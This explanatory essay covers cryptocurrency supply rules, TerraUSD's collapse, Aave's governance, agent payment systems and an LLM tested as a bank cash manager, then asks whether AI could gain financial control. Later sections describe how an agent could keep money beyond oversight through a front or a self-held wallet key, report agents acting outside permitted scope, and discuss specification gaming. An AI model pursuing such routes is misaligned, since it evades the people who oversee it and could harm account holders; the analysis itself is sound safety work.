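Anyone can write a version of Bitcoin with a higher limit, but other people have to run it. Thousands of people and companies operate nodes, computers that check every block against the rules. If a miner claimed four coins today instead of 3.125, the nodes would reject the block and the miner would get nothing. To raise the limit, its supporters would have to persuade most node operators, miners and exchanges to install new software. If only some agreed, the network would split into two currencies, as it did in 2017 when a dispute over block size produced Bitcoin Cash. Bitcoin owners also have a strong reason to refuse, because extra coins would dilute the value of their own.

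### A fixed supply without a stable value

A Bitcoin cost about $69,000 in November 2021 and about $16,000 a year later. The number of coins grew by less than 2% over that year, so the fall came almost entirely from lower demand. The supply rule does not respond to demand, so only the price adjusts. Friedman's money growth rule had a similar weakness when velocity changed.

A shop that set its prices in Bitcoin would have had to more than quadruple them that year to earn the same number of dollars. Borrowers face the opposite risk, that Bitcoin's price will rise. A price list published beside Jones (2026), *Aave proposes Cayman foundation for DAO intellectual property*, put Bitcoin at $86,084. At that price, someone who had borrowed one Bitcoin when it was worth $16,000 would owe more than five times as many dollars.

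### How TerraUSD kept its price at one dollar

A stablecoin is a digital token meant to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar. Most large issuers hold dollars or government bonds to back their tokens. Terraform Labs, founded by Do Kwon and Daniel Shin in 2018, backed its stablecoin, TerraUSD, with another of its own tokens, Luna. *Anatomy of a Run* (Liu, Makarov and Schoar, 2023) uses blockchain records to trace the system's growth and collapse.

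A smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, let anyone exchange one TerraUSD for a dollar's worth of Luna, or the reverse. It destroyed the tokens it took in and created the ones it paid out.

Suppose TerraUSD slips to 98 cents while Luna costs $80. A trader buys a million TerraUSD for $980,000, exchanges them for 12,500 Luna and sells those for $1 million, making $20,000 before fees. The purchase pushes the price of TerraUSD up, and the contract removes the million TerraUSD from circulation. If TerraUSD rises to $1.02, traders do the reverse and the supply grows. Unlike Bitcoin's rule, this rule adjusts the supply to demand.

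But the contract limited these exchanges by charging a fee that rose with their volume, to stop traders from manipulating the Luna price it used. From February 2022 the contract could handle $293 million a day at low fees. At that pace, redeeming all 18.5 billion TerraUSD in existence that May would have taken 63 days. Some traders had paid a 30% fee in November 2021. At that rate, a trader would get only 70 cents' worth of Luna for each TerraUSD, and so would have no reason to pay more than 70 cents for one.

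The contract also had to create more Luna as Luna's price fell. The next table shows how much Luna it would create for a billion TerraUSD, ignoring fees.

| Price of Luna | New Luna |
|---|---|
| $80 | 12.5 million |
| $8 | 125 million |
| $0.08 | 12.5 billion |
| $0.00008 | 12.5 trillion |

Creating Luna does not create value to pay people with. Let V be what all the Luna would be worth if there were no TerraUSD to redeem, N the number of Luna and D the number of TerraUSD. If everyone redeems at a Luna price of p, there will be N + D/p Luna, worth V in total, so

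p = (V − D) / N.

If V is $40 billion and there are 400 million Luna and 18 billion TerraUSD, the price of one Luna is $55. If V falls to $20 billion, the price falls to $5. If V falls below $18 billion, no positive price is possible, however many Luna the contract creates.

If investors had carefully allowed for this dilution and paid $55 from the start, redemptions would not necessarily have lowered the price. But Liu and colleagues concluded from social media discussions that many investors valued Luna with little regard to how much TerraUSD it had to support.

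### The people behind the algorithm

Just before the crash, about 12 billion of the 18.5 billion TerraUSD was in Anchor, a lending program that paid depositors about 19.5% a year. Comparable programs paid 2–3% on other stablecoins in early 2022. Anchor's income did not cover its payments to depositors, and by April 2022 the subsidy that made up the difference had reached $6 million a day.

The code fixed the terms of exchange, but people at Terraform also had a lot of control over how much TerraUSD existed. Liu and colleagues found that 26 addresses had made 90% of the exchanges of Luna into TerraUSD, and that Terraform controlled 24 of those addresses. In November 2021, voters approved Kwon's proposals to convert 88.7 million Luna from a community fund into TerraUSD, which raised the supply of TerraUSD from 2.5 billion to 6.5 billion.

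In May 2021 TerraUSD fell below 92 cents and then recovered, which Kwon presented as proof that the algorithm worked. According to the Department of Justice's *Do Kwon superseding indictment* (2025), the algorithm had failed and Kwon had arranged for a high-frequency trading firm to buy large amounts of TerraUSD. The department's *Crypto-Enabled Fraudster Sentenced For Orchestrating $40 Billion Fraud* reports that Kwon pleaded guilty to fraud in August 2025 and received a 15-year sentence.

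### The run of May 2022

Luna peaked at $119 on 5 April 2022 and then fell along with other cryptocurrencies. Depositors began leaving Anchor faster. The table combines the account by Liu and colleagues with dates from *Investigating shocking events in the Ethereum stablecoin ecosystem through temporal multilayer graph* (2024) and *Hourly Data Reveals Terra's Downfall*. The Luna Foundation Guard was a non-profit that Kwon had set up to hold reserves for TerraUSD.

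| Date | What happened to the tokens | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 May | TerraUSD fell as much as 2.5% below a dollar on one exchange | Two large holders withdrew about 400 million from Anchor; Terraform's trading programs bought TerraUSD |
| 8 May | TerraUSD traded at about 99 cents | The foundation used its reserves, and many small investors bought |
| 9 May | Luna's total value fell to that of TerraUSD, which dropped to 75 cents | Withdrawals from Anchor sped up late in the evening |
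| 10 May | TerraUSD stayed well below a dollar | The foundation sold Bitcoin to defend the price |
| 11 May | TerraUSD briefly recovered to 80 cents; the supply of Luna began to explode | Kwon endorsed a community proposal, number 1164, as a last defence |
| 12 May | Luna had lost almost 99% of its value | The largest depositors had taken out nearly all their money |
| 13 May | TerraUSD fell below 20 cents | Terra's operators halted the blockchain, and the exchange Binance suspended trading in Luna |

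The 2024 timeline gives a different price for 9 May, 35 cents, possibly because the price was moving so fast. According to an audit that Liu and colleagues cite, Terraform and the foundation spent about $2.5 billion on the defence, but *Emergency Management and Recovery of Luna Classic* (2022) puts the Bitcoin alone at over $3 billion. The audit lists the coins spent, so its figure is probably more accurate.

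A routine decision may have helped start the run. At 9:44 p.m. on 7 May, Terraform took 150 million TerraUSD out of an exchange, as planned, to set up a new pool there. Four minutes later, one of the two large holders withdrew 85 million from Anchor and sold all of it in a single trade. The other had moved its tokens to the same blockchain that afternoon but sold them only after the price began to fall. Liu and colleagues attribute the run to growing doubts about the whole system, not to manipulation by one trader.

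Between 11 and 13 May, the supply of Luna rose from under a billion to 5.89 trillion. The contract worked as written, but each new batch of Luna lowered the price, which made the next batch bigger. Each Luna also carried one vote on changes to the system, so buyers of nearly worthless new Luna could have taken over the network. Terraform exchanged a large amount of its own TerraUSD for Luna to keep its dominant position.

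During a bank run, a central bank can lend banks the money that depositors want, but Terra's code could create only Luna, which holders were trying to sell. The reserves covered about 14% of the TerraUSD in existence. A year earlier, there was much less TerraUSD to support, and investors did not know that anyone was supporting it.

Everyone could watch the withdrawals on the blockchain, but some responded faster than others. Holders with more than 10 million TerraUSD in Anchor lost 26% on average, and those with less than 1,000 lost 76%. *A Luna-tic Stablecoin Crash* (Uhlig, 2022) estimates that most holders waited to redeem until a suspension looked rather likely. The run resembles the one in Danielsson and Uthemann's model, where a public signal leads investors to expect others to leave and the fastest get out first.

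Terra's developers started a new blockchain two weeks later, without an algorithmic stablecoin.

### How a lending program sets its rate

Aave, another set of smart contracts, lets depositors pool tokens for others to borrow. It requires collateral worth more than the loan instead of estimating each borrower's probability of default, so it allocates credit to people who already own assets. If the collateral's value falls too far, the program lets others repay the loan and take collateral. EconoTimes' *Aave V4 Bitcoin Borrowing Plan Faces DAO Vote Before Launch* (2026) describes a plan with a collateral factor of 78%. If that means someone can borrow at most 78% of their Bitcoin's value, the car buyer from the earlier example would need about $12,800 of Bitcoin to borrow her $10,000.

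The interest rate depends on U, the share of the pool that borrowers have taken. It rises gently up to a chosen level U* and steeply above it:

- Up to U*: rate = r₀ + s₁ × U / U*
- Above U*: rate = r₀ + s₁ + s₂ × (U − U*) / (1 − U*)

Here r₀ is the starting rate, and s₁ and s₂ set how fast it rises. The table uses invented values of 0% for r₀, 5% for s₁, 60% for s₂ and 90% for U*. The pool holds $100 million, and the program takes no cut.

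| Amount borrowed | Borrowers pay | Depositors earn |
|---|---|---|
| $45 million | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| $90 million | 5% | 4.5% |
| $95 million | 35% | 33.3% |
| $100 million | 65% | 65% |

Once borrowers have taken all the deposited funds, depositors cannot withdraw. The formula raises interest rates steeply as that point nears, which gives borrowers a reason to repay and attracts new deposits. Unlike a central bank's rate decisions, the formula does not depend on inflation or jobs.

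Anchor also set its borrowing rate by formula, at 2% plus 42% times the share of deposits lent out. When half the deposits were lent out, borrowers paid 23%, which was enough to pay depositors 11.5%. Anchor had promised depositors about 19.5% and had to cover the difference with rewards on its collateral and with subsidies. Aave has no such gap, because it pays depositors out of what borrowers pay.

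### Could machine learning set these rates?

Researchers have used Aave's data to test machine learning as a way to set interest rates. *Optimal risk-aware interest rates for decentralized lending protocols* (2025) used deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, to find a better formula for one pool. In tests on past data, Aave's two-slope formula managed risk poorly when borrowers had taken nearly all the available funds. The deep-learning model did better, but a simpler rule that adapts to conditions did about as well, so the case for a more complex model is weak, at least in that pool. *From Rules to Rewards* (2025) trained reinforcement-learning models on Aave's records to adjust rates.

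These are research experiments, so they do not show how many live programs use machine learning. Past records also cannot fully show how people would respond to a new way of setting rates, which was Lucas's objection to learned monetary policy. If a lending program adopted such a model, people could limit how far and how often it moved the rate.

### Who votes on the code

Holders of Aave's governance token vote on the program's rules, with one vote per token, and can delegate their votes. *Who to regulate?*, an ECB working paper by Born, Gati and colleagues, studied Aave and three other programs in 2022 and 2023. In each, the 100 largest holders had more than 80% of the tokens. Some of those holders were exchanges, which may have been keeping tokens for many customers, so the figure could overstate the concentration. But the researchers could not identify about a third of the top voters,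 and most were delegates.

Proposals about risk settings, such as how much people can borrow against an asset, were the most common kind. Specialist firms often draft them. LlamaRisk, for example, proposed the 78% figure for Bitcoin loans and a cap of 300 Bitcoins. EconoTimes' *Aave Voters Advance Native Bitcoin Collateral Plan Toward Onchain Vote* (2026) reports that, according to the company behind the plan, it passed a preliminary vote in November 2026 with 100% support. A firm whose recommendations always pass would have much of the real authority, but one unanimous vote is not enough to show that LlamaRisk's always do.

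Votes on money are often closer. Cryptoast's *Conflit chez Aave* describes a non-binding vote in early 2026 on about $51 million of funding for Aave Labs, the company that develops the program. The proposal passed by 622,300 votes to 497,100. Marc Zeller, a prominent opponent, calculated that it would have failed without about 233,000 votes linked to Aave Labs. There are 16 million tokens, so holders of less than 4% of them were enough to pass the proposal.

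Token holders can act quickly in an emergency. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it held $3.3 billion of the reserves behind USDC, a stablecoin pegged to the dollar. USDC fell to 87 cents. MakerDAO, a program that issues a stablecoin called DAI, had about $3.1 billion of USDC among its assets. Within 48 hours, its token holders voted to cut the amount of DAI that people could create from USDC each day from 950 million to 250 million and to raise the fee for doing so to 1%. Born and colleagues warn, however, that having to vote can delay urgent repairs.

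### How large are these systems?

American commercial banks held roughly $18 trillion of deposits in 2025. All the Bitcoins in existence are worth about $1.7 trillion at $86,084 each, almost a tenth as much. TerraUSD peaked at only $18.5 billion. Born and colleagues put the assets in Aave at $5.4 billion in May 2023. Aave has grown a lot since, but even $50 billion would be less than 0.3% of American deposits.

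The comparison overstates Bitcoin's importance as money, because most owners hold it as an investment and rarely spend it. Buying Bitcoin doesn't reduce bank deposits, since the payment moves to the seller's account. Lending programs such as Aave don't create deposits, and neither do credit funds.

### Who controls the code?

The three tests of control give a different result for each system.

| | Who sets the objective? | Who can overrule the code? | Does anyone do so? |
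|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | Its founder chose the limit, and users keep it by running the software | Most node operators, miners and exchanges, acting together | Not on the supply limit |
| TerraUSD | Terraform | Luna holders by voting, and the network's operators by halting it | Yes, but too late to save it |
| Aave | Token holders | Token holders and, in some emergencies, people close to the company | Yes, through regular votes |

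Like Aave's formula, TerraUSD's code made delegated decisions, but the people in charge struggled to use their authority. Liu and colleagues found that the system's complexity made it hard even for insiders to judge the risks and adjust the settings. Voters in Anchor held a separate token that gained from high deposit rates. They approved a gradual cut in those rates on 23 March 2022, but it took effect only on 1 May, six days before the run. Halting redemptions earlier would have limited the amount of new Luna issued, but it would have broken the promise that gave TerraUSD its value.

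Bitcoin comes closest to code that nobody can change. No single person, company or government can raise its supply limit for everyone, though its users could do so together. In 2016, most users of Ethereum, another blockchain, installed new software to reverse a large theft from an investment fund, even though the fund's code had allowed the thief to take the money. Those who objected kept the old version running, and its currency still trades separately.

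## Could AI agents hold and move money on their own?

AI agents can already pay for goods and online services with a card or crypto wallet that a person has set up. Holding money independently of any person is much harder, because banks must know who their customers are and can freeze accounts, though crypto wallets remove some of these obstacles. A payment only moves money that already exists, so an agent that can pay for things does not control the money supply.

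### How an agent pays

Suppose a customer asks an agent to buy running shoes for no more than $150. Someone has to check who the customer is and whether the agent may act for them. The card issuer or wallet then authorises the payment, the money moves to the seller (settlement), and the customer may later dispute the purchase.

An open standard, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, calls the customer's signed instruction a mandate. The customer can either review the final basket and sign for that purchase alone, or sign a set of limits in advance, such as a type of shoe and a $150 maximum, and let the agent sign for a purchase later. Ordinary software then checks the agent's purchase against the limits. AP2 treats the agent as a possible attacker, so no LLM may run the screen on which the customer signs.

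AP2 works with different payment methods. The next table compares Visa's card system for agents with x402, a stablecoin system that began at the crypto exchange Coinbase.

| Step | Visa Intelligent Commerce | x402 |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | The customer gives an instruction and can set limits | The wallet's owner puts in money and can set limits |
| Identity check | The agent's company registers with Visa, and the card issuer can check the customer | x402 requires none, but Coinbase screens both sides of the payments it handles |
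| Authorisation | The customer confirms the instruction, and the issuer approves the payment | The wallet signs the payment at the agent's request |
| Settlement | The issuer pays the seller's bank | The stablecoins move on a blockchain in about a second |
| Dispute | The customer can ask the issuer to reverse the payment | Nobody can reverse the payment, but the seller can send a refund |

Visa requires the company behind an agent to register its legal name and either a business number or details of the bank that handles its card payments. When a customer adds a card, Visa gives the agent a substitute for the card number. The card issuer may ask the customer for proof of identity, such as a one-time code. The customer also sets up a passkey, a login stored on their phone or computer. If this fails, the agent cannot buy anything for that customer unless Visa has approved an exception.

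Visa's *Intelligent Commerce Developer Guide* (2025) describes a process in which the agent shows the customer several products and can use the card only after the customer picks one. According to PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers*, customers can also set dollar limits, restrict the kinds of shop, or ask to approve purchases as they happen.

x402 is for software that buys from other software, often for less than a dollar. Suppose an agent writing a market report needs a price from a database that charges one cent per query. As Coinbase's *How x402 works* explains, the database's server replies to the query with its price, the address to pay and the tokens it accepts. The agent repeats the query with a signed payment attached. A third company, called a facilitator, checks the payment. The server looks up the price, the facilitator settles the payment,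 and the server sends the answer.

The signature covers the amount, the recipient and an expiry time, so a dishonest server cannot change a one-cent payment to a hundred dollars. But nobody can reverse the payment if the answer is useless. Coinbase therefore recommends spending limits. If the owner allows $1 per payment and $20 a day, a malfunctioning agent can lose at most $20 a day. The limits are optional, and Coinbase's tools offer them in only one programming language. Cloudflare's *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions* proposes a version with delayed settlement, which would leave time for disputes.

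Card disputes could be difficult too. AP2 preserves the signed mandates and receipts as evidence but does not specify how to resolve a dispute. If the agent buys shoes that the customer dislikes but that meet every limit the customer signed, the record will probably support the seller's case.

### How many payments do agents make?

Card payments by agents are still rare. Visa had counted only "hundreds" by December 2025, according to Small Business Trends' *Visa Leads Push for AI-Powered Shopping as Secure Transactions Take Off*. Visa (2026) announced in November that more than 175 card issuers in 45 markets had joined its programme to prepare for such payments, and over 140 companies on the sellers' side were joining. Mastercard told investors that its numbers were growing every week but were not yet significant, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership*.

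Stablecoin payments are far more numerous but very small. *x402*, published by the payment technology company Spark, cites Coinbase figures of 165 million payments by April 2026, worth about $50 million in total, or 30 cents each on average. Upstart's marketplace lends about $50 million in a little over a day. The payment count includes some tests, because Coinbase tells sellers to complete a paid request before it lists them in its directory.

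These figures do not show how many payments a person approved individually. In June 2026, people were still making most of the purchases that agents recommended, according to *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a speech by a deputy governor of the Bank of England. With x402, the owner can approve the spending once by funding the wallet, and the agent can then pay without asking again.

Visa tested 22 AI models on 15 shopping tasks in which they had to question a customer and then buy either a suitable product or nothing. The models failed 42.8% of the runs. In 54% of the failed runs, or about 23% of all runs, the model bought something unsuitable or bought before it had learned what the customer needed. Visa sells services meant to make agents' purchases safer, so it benefits from publicising the problem. The benchmark does not yet cover checkout or payment.

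### An LLM as a bank's cash manager

Banks pay one another much larger sums in reserves, through systems such as Fedwire in the United States and CHAPS in Britain. A bank's cash manager decides how much to borrow from the central bank at the start of the day, against collateral, and when to send each payment. Borrowing too much wastes money, but borrowing too little delays payments, including those that other banks are relying on to make their own.

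In *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, a Bank for International Settlements working paper, Aldasoro and Desai (2025) asked OpenAI's o3 model to play this role. They described three situations in a few sentences and ran each ten times.

| Situation | Usual choice | Runs with that choice |
|---|---|---|
| The bank has $10 and two $1 payments to make. It may have to make an urgent $10 payment next. | Hold both small payments | 10 of 10 |
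| The bank has $10 and payments of $1 and $2 to make. It has a 90% chance of receiving $2 now and a 50% chance of having to make an urgent $10 payment next. | Send $1 and hold $2 | 9 of 10 |
| The bank must choose its starting funds, which cost 1.5%. It has $5 to pay now and a 90% chance of an urgent $10 payment next. In each period it has a 99% chance of receiving $5. | Start with $5 | 8 of 10 |

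Changing the amounts to thousands, millions or billions of dollars made no difference in the first situation, and neither did replacing "urgent" with words such as "important". Aldasoro and Desai conclude that a general-purpose model could automate routine cash management.

The results are better evidence that the model was consistent than that it chose well. In the first situation, it held both payments in every run, even when the chance of an urgent payment was only 0.5%. The instructions did not specify the cost of delay. If holding the $2 cost 1% (2 cents), this choice would make sense only if delaying the urgent $10 payment cost at least $4. A payment with a strict legal deadline could cost that much to delay, but the model had no information about whether there was such a deadline.

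In the second situation, the model seems to have chosen a poor compromise, which the researchers call not fully optimal. If the incoming $2 did not arrive, the bank would be unable to make the urgent payment whether it had sent the $1 payment, leaving $9, or the $2 payment, leaving $8. If the $2 did arrive, the bank could make the urgent payment in either case. By sending $1, the model therefore settled half as much with the same chance of falling short.

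Starting with $5 in the third situation was sensible, but the model's summary of its reasoning underestimated the risk of having to borrow more. It put the risk at 0.045%, which covers only the case in which both incoming payments fail to arrive. If the urgent payment comes, one missing payment is enough to leave the bank short, so the risk is about 1.8%. A bank that checked only the model's final choice would have missed this mistake, which could matter more with other numbers.

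The researchers also gave ChatGPT's agent mode an online form with similar questions, and it opened the form and answered them all without help. When a question described suspicious instructions, such as several $50 million transfers from a client who usually sent $1 million to $5 million, the agent tended to ask for human review.

No real money moved in these hypothetical scenarios. Aldasoro and Desai did not give the model the rules of any real payment system, and only one bank was making decisions. If every bank held back payments as readily as o3 did, each could end up waiting for money from the others. The researchers leave such interactions to future work. They also warn that a model might fail in an unprecedented crisis, that staff could lose the skill to take over, and that banks might depend on too few suppliers. In the abstract of the journal version, they write more cautiously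 that such models "may assist" with routine decisions.

A bank could give an agent full control of this job without giving it control of the money supply. The agent could add reserves for the day by borrowing more in the morning, but the central bank sets the terms of those loans and requires collateral.

Companies' AI agents could affect credit more if they all moved deposits out of the same bank, which might then have to stop lending. Payment Expert's *IMF argues against AI payments* (2026) reports a warning from the International Monetary Fund that payment agents, like AI traders, could act in unison.

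### What an agent would need to keep money

To gain lasting financial power, an agent would need a source of funds, an account, a legal owner or someone to act as one, and payments that others could not reverse. Creating money would require much more. The next table compares what an agent would face at a bank and with a crypto wallet.

| What the agent needs | At a bank | With a crypto wallet |
|---|---|---|
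| Funds | Someone has to pay money in | Someone has to send tokens |
| An account | The bank must identify the customer | Software can create a wallet without an identity check |
| A legal owner | A person or company must own the account | Whoever has the key can spend, whoever the legal owner is |
| Freedom from reversal | The bank can freeze the account and sometimes recover payments | Payments are final, but some issuers can block their tokens |
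| Power to create money | A banking licence, capital and, in practice, access to reserves | The wallet cannot create bank deposits |

The law currently treats an AI system as property, so it cannot own things itself. A company can own an account, but its bank will normally ask which people own or control the company. An agent would therefore need a front, a person or company that holds the account for it. The front would keep formal authority over the money. If the front simply followed the agent's instructions, the agent would have real authority, but only until the front changed its mind or a court froze the account.

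Who holds a wallet's key matters more than who legally owns the wallet. Customers who use Coinbase's managed wallets never handle the key, so an agent cannot copy it and take the money elsewhere. But if an agent created its own wallet, earned stablecoins by selling reports and had the only copy of the key, switching off the agent would stop it from spending the money, but nobody could recover the money by ordinary means. Within that wallet, the agent would have reached the last of the four degrees of control, in which nobody can overrule it.

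Even then, others could limit what the agent did with the money. Circle can block an address from using its stablecoin, USDC, though Bitcoin has no issuer that could do this. Coinbase refuses payments that fail its sanctions and risk checks, but anyone may run a facilitator, so the agent could look for one with weaker checks. An agent that wanted dollars in a bank account would usually have to go through an exchange that identifies its customers. The agent would also need a computer to run on, and the computer's owner could shut the agent down.

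A rich agent could lend its tokens and so allocate some credit, as a credit fund does. To create dollars by lending, it would need control of a bank. Regulators vet a bank's owners and managers, set its capital requirements and can withdraw its licence. Central banks open reserve accounts mainly for banks, so even a large wallet does not give an agent access to reserves.

### Theft, disruption and control

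These barriers apply to an agent that asks for access, but an agent could also break in. During tests in 2026, AI agents acted outside their permitted scope on real computer systems, so agents may not respect limits that exist only in their instructions. The incidents do not show that an agent could break into a bank's payment system and stay there while staff tried to remove it.

Breeden called AI's growing ability to carry out cyberattacks her most immediate concern for financial stability, mainly because criminals or hostile states could use it. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, asked for tighter safeguards on AI agents the same month, as Seers reported for Reuters.

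Breeden did not describe any case in which an AI system had taken control of a bank, a payment system or a central bank. She was arguing for stronger defences, so she had good reason to mention any she knew of. Her silence is only limited evidence that there were none, because a bank might keep such an incident secret, and the speech cannot cover anything after June 2026.

Even a successful theft would not give an agent control of the money supply. If an agent moved $50 million from a company's account to an accomplice's, the total amount of money would stay the same. In 2016, hackers stole $81 million from the account that Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, held at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, but Bangladesh Bank continued to run the country's monetary policy.

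Disruption could do more damage to the economy. If an attack shut down a large bank for a week, its customers would still own their deposits but could not spend them, and firms might miss wage or loan payments. The bank would also stop making new loans. The money supply could then shrink as existing borrowers repaid, but the attacker would not choose its size or who got credit.

Changing a bank's records would come closer. Suppose an agent added $100 million to an account without a matching loan. On paper, the public would have $100 million more, but the bank's books would no longer balance. If the account holder then paid someone at another bank, the first bank would lose real reserves equal to the payment. Staff could cancel whatever remained in the account, and the bank would bear the loss on the rest. To control the money supply, the agent would have to keep making such changes at many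 banks, or at the central bank, while preventing people from correcting the records, restoring backups or shutting down the affected systems.

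## Could control pass to AI systems without anyone deciding it?

A bank could keep giving an AI system more decisions until nobody could manage without it, so the system could gain control without breaking in. People would still have the right to overrule the system but would lack the time, skill or fallback to do so, which is the state called dependence above.

Parts of finance could well become dependent on AI in this way. There is much less support for the claim that people would lose control of money or credit altogether. Some of the same evidence suggests that control is moving to the companies that own the systems.

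### The argument for gradual loss of control

In *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023, revised June 2024), Danielsson and Uthemann predict that AI will take over higher and higher functions "by stealth", even if the authorities prefer to be cautious, because it will cost less than people and often do better. In *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* (2025), they add that people cannot effectively oversee systems that work at machine speed.

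The historian Yuval Noah Harari told a Bank for International Settlements conference in May 2024 that AI could make finance too complicated for anyone to understand, according to The Sociable's *AI in the financial system could spell ‘the end of democracy’* (2024). In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in one role after another, without any AI system planning it.

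Together, these authors supply five premises.

| Premise | Who argues for it |
|---|---|
| Competition rewards firms that automate decisions | Danielsson and Uthemann; Kulveit and colleagues |
| People lose the speed or skill to check the decisions | Danielsson and Uthemann |
| Finance becomes too complex for people to understand | Harari |
| Most firms rely on the same few suppliers | Danielsson and Uthemann |
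| Withdrawing the systems becomes too costly | Danielsson and Uthemann |

Competition, the loss of human skills and the difficulty of removing AI systems would be enough to make a single bank dependent on them. Complexity and shared suppliers could spread that dependence to other banks and to the regulators who might otherwise step in.

### Why competition discourages checking

Suppose a lender pays $50 to have an officer check each $10,000 loan that its software approves. The checks pay for themselves if they prevent a $5,000 loss on one loan in 100. If better software approves only one such loan in 500, the lender spends $25,000 on checks to save $5,000. A rival that drops the checks saves $50 on each loan and loses an average of $10 more to bad loans, so it can charge 0.4 percentage points less on a one-year loan.

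The checks might still be worth keeping for a crisis, when the software has to handle conditions that were not in its data. But Danielsson and Uthemann cite a database in which a typical developed country has a systemic financial crisis in one year in 43. If the risk is the same every year, a lender that keeps the checks has a 79% chance of going ten years without a crisis, while paying for checks that seem to achieve little.

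The best counterargument is that lenders bear the consequences of their own mistakes. A bank that makes bad loans loses its owners' capital, and one that unlawfully refuses people credit can be sued. Danielsson and Uthemann themselves suggest that worry about AI's mistakes may be the main obstacle to its adoption.

This discipline is weaker than it looks, because owners do not bear all of a large loss. Suppose a bank's owners have $8 million at stake, and a new lending strategy earns an extra $1 million in 98 years out of 100 but loses $60 million in each of the other two. On average, the strategy loses $220,000 a year. But the owners can lose only their $8 million, so they gain about $820,000 a year on average, and depositors or the public cover the rest of the losses. Banks had this incentive long before AI, but an AI system told to maximise the owners' profit could find such strategies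 without anyone asking for them.

Automation may also make it easier for managers to deny responsibility. Prosecutors can charge a rogue trader but not a program, and a bank that ignored the warning signs could claim it had not foreseen what the program would do. Regulators can still fine the bank, as the SEC fined Knight Capital, and higher capital requirements would make owners bear more of the losses. Competition creates strong pressure to automate, but governments can change how much firms gain by automating.

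### How advice becomes a decision

Danielsson and Uthemann expect institutions to use AI more as it succeeds. An institution first uses it for simple, repetitive tasks. The system does well and costs less than staff, so managers give it harder ones. People review its advice carefully at first, then less carefully once it has been right many times. Eventually no person can give the advice instead, and there may be "no alternative to accepting" it.

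An AI system's success at easy tasks is weak evidence of how it would do at the hardest ones. The next table shows part of Danielsson and Uthemann's assessment of financial authorities' tasks.

| Task | Data to learn from | Objectives | Harm from mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fraud and checking compliance | Ample | Clear | Small |
| Routine forecasting | Ample | Mostly clear | Moderate |
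| Dealing with the failure of a large bank | Rare | Complex | Severe |
| Dealing with a global crisis | Very rare or none | Complex and conflicting | Very severe |

A 2025 paper compares this to the Peter principle, the idea that organisations promote people until they reach a job they cannot do.

Financial authorities still seem to use AI mainly for easier tasks. In the 2024 revision, Danielsson and Uthemann reported that it mostly helped with routine forecasts, basic text analysis and low-level data processing, though they called their evidence anecdotal. Zhou Xiaochuan, a former governor of China's central bank, said in October 2025 that AI was not yet significantly affecting monetary policy, according to MNI's *Market Regulators Need To Look At AI Impact*. Yicai Global's *AI Is Reshaping Global Finance But Isn’t Fit to Shape Monetary Policy* reports that he also considered AI incapable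 of making monetary policy decisions.

Zhou's view is useful evidence about the present, but it does not rebut the argument that AI could gain control by stealth. Danielsson and Uthemann agree that AI is poorly suited to the most serious decisions, yet fear that institutions will come to use it for them anyway.

A stronger reply is that people don't have to check every decision or match the software's speed if they choose the objective and set limits beforehand. For example, Fannie Mae decides how much risk its mortgage software accepts, and a trading firm can cap its program's holdings.

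But it is hard to write an objective that covers every case. A lender might tell a system to maximise lending while keeping defaults in the first year below 5%. The system could favour loans whose payments jump in the second year, which would meet the target but increase the lender's losses. Danielsson and Uthemann give the example of EURISKO, a program that beat its human opponents at a naval war game in the 1980s by sinking its own slowest ships so that the rest of the fleet could manoeuvre. The organisers changed the rules after each of its three victories and finally told its creator that he and his program were no longer welcome, which was easy to do because nothing depended on the program.

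### Can people control what they do not understand?

In his 2024 talk, Harari guessed that 1% of people understood the financial system and asked what would happen if AI brought that figure to zero. He said that no president or central banker would then understand finance, and power could shift from people to algorithms. He thought this would end democracy, because voters could no longer hold anyone accountable for economic decisions. But he thought people could still avoid this by building good human institutions.

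Officials have taken charge before without fully understanding what had gone wrong. In 2008, governments decided which banks to rescue even though nobody had an overview of the market for structured credit, in which banks bundle loans together and sell claims on them. Danielsson and Uthemann explain that in a severe crisis politicians take charge, because only they have the legitimacy to change the law or redistribute large sums. Switzerland, for example, used emergency law in 2023 to push through the takeover of Credit Suisse.

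These cases are good evidence that control does not require complete understanding. But officials had days or weeks to act, and they could call on people who knew the banks' main assets and debts. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to shorten a crisis to minutes or hours, so it could be over before ministers meet.

Danielsson and Uthemann's proposed remedies would take some decisions even further from people. Besides the automatic emergency lending described earlier, they suggest that a central bank's own AI could simulate possible interventions during a crisis and carry out the best one, either automatically or with a person supervising. The AI could then decide which institutions received reserves and on what terms. Officials could change the system afterwards, but that might be too late to save a bank it had wrongly refused to help.

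Complexity is also partly a choice, because people don't have to accept every complication that AI makes possible. Regulators already approve banks' risk models and require firms to test trading algorithms. They could refuse to approve a model or financial product that its seller cannot explain, though this would reduce efficiency somewhat and firms would lobby against it.

### A few suppliers and many systems

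Danielsson and Uthemann expect most financial firms to buy their AI from a few suppliers, because only the largest can afford the necessary staff, data and computing power. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, cost more than $100 million to train. In the British surveys, the top three model suppliers accounted for 44% of the supply relationships that firms reported in 2024 and 54% in 2026.

Even so, rival systems do not form a single actor. One bank's model may accept a borrower whom another bank's model refuses, and the banks compete for the same customers. This is a good objection to the idea of one machine taking over finance, but a weaker one to the argument by Kulveit and colleagues that people could lose influence without any coordination between AI systems, because each firm has its own reasons to automate.

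AI systems with no common plan can also act alike. Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund, warned in December 2026 that AI agents in financial markets might behave like a herd, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *الصين تدرس تداعيات الذكاء الاصطناعي على السياسة النقدية*.

A regulator that used the same AI supplier as the banks could miss the same risks they do. Suppose a bank's system misses 10% of dangerous investments and the regulator's separate system misses 10% of those, so 1% go undetected. If both use the same model and it makes the same mistakes for each, 10% go undetected. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore advise authorities to use different systems from the firms they supervise and to consult several suppliers on important questions.

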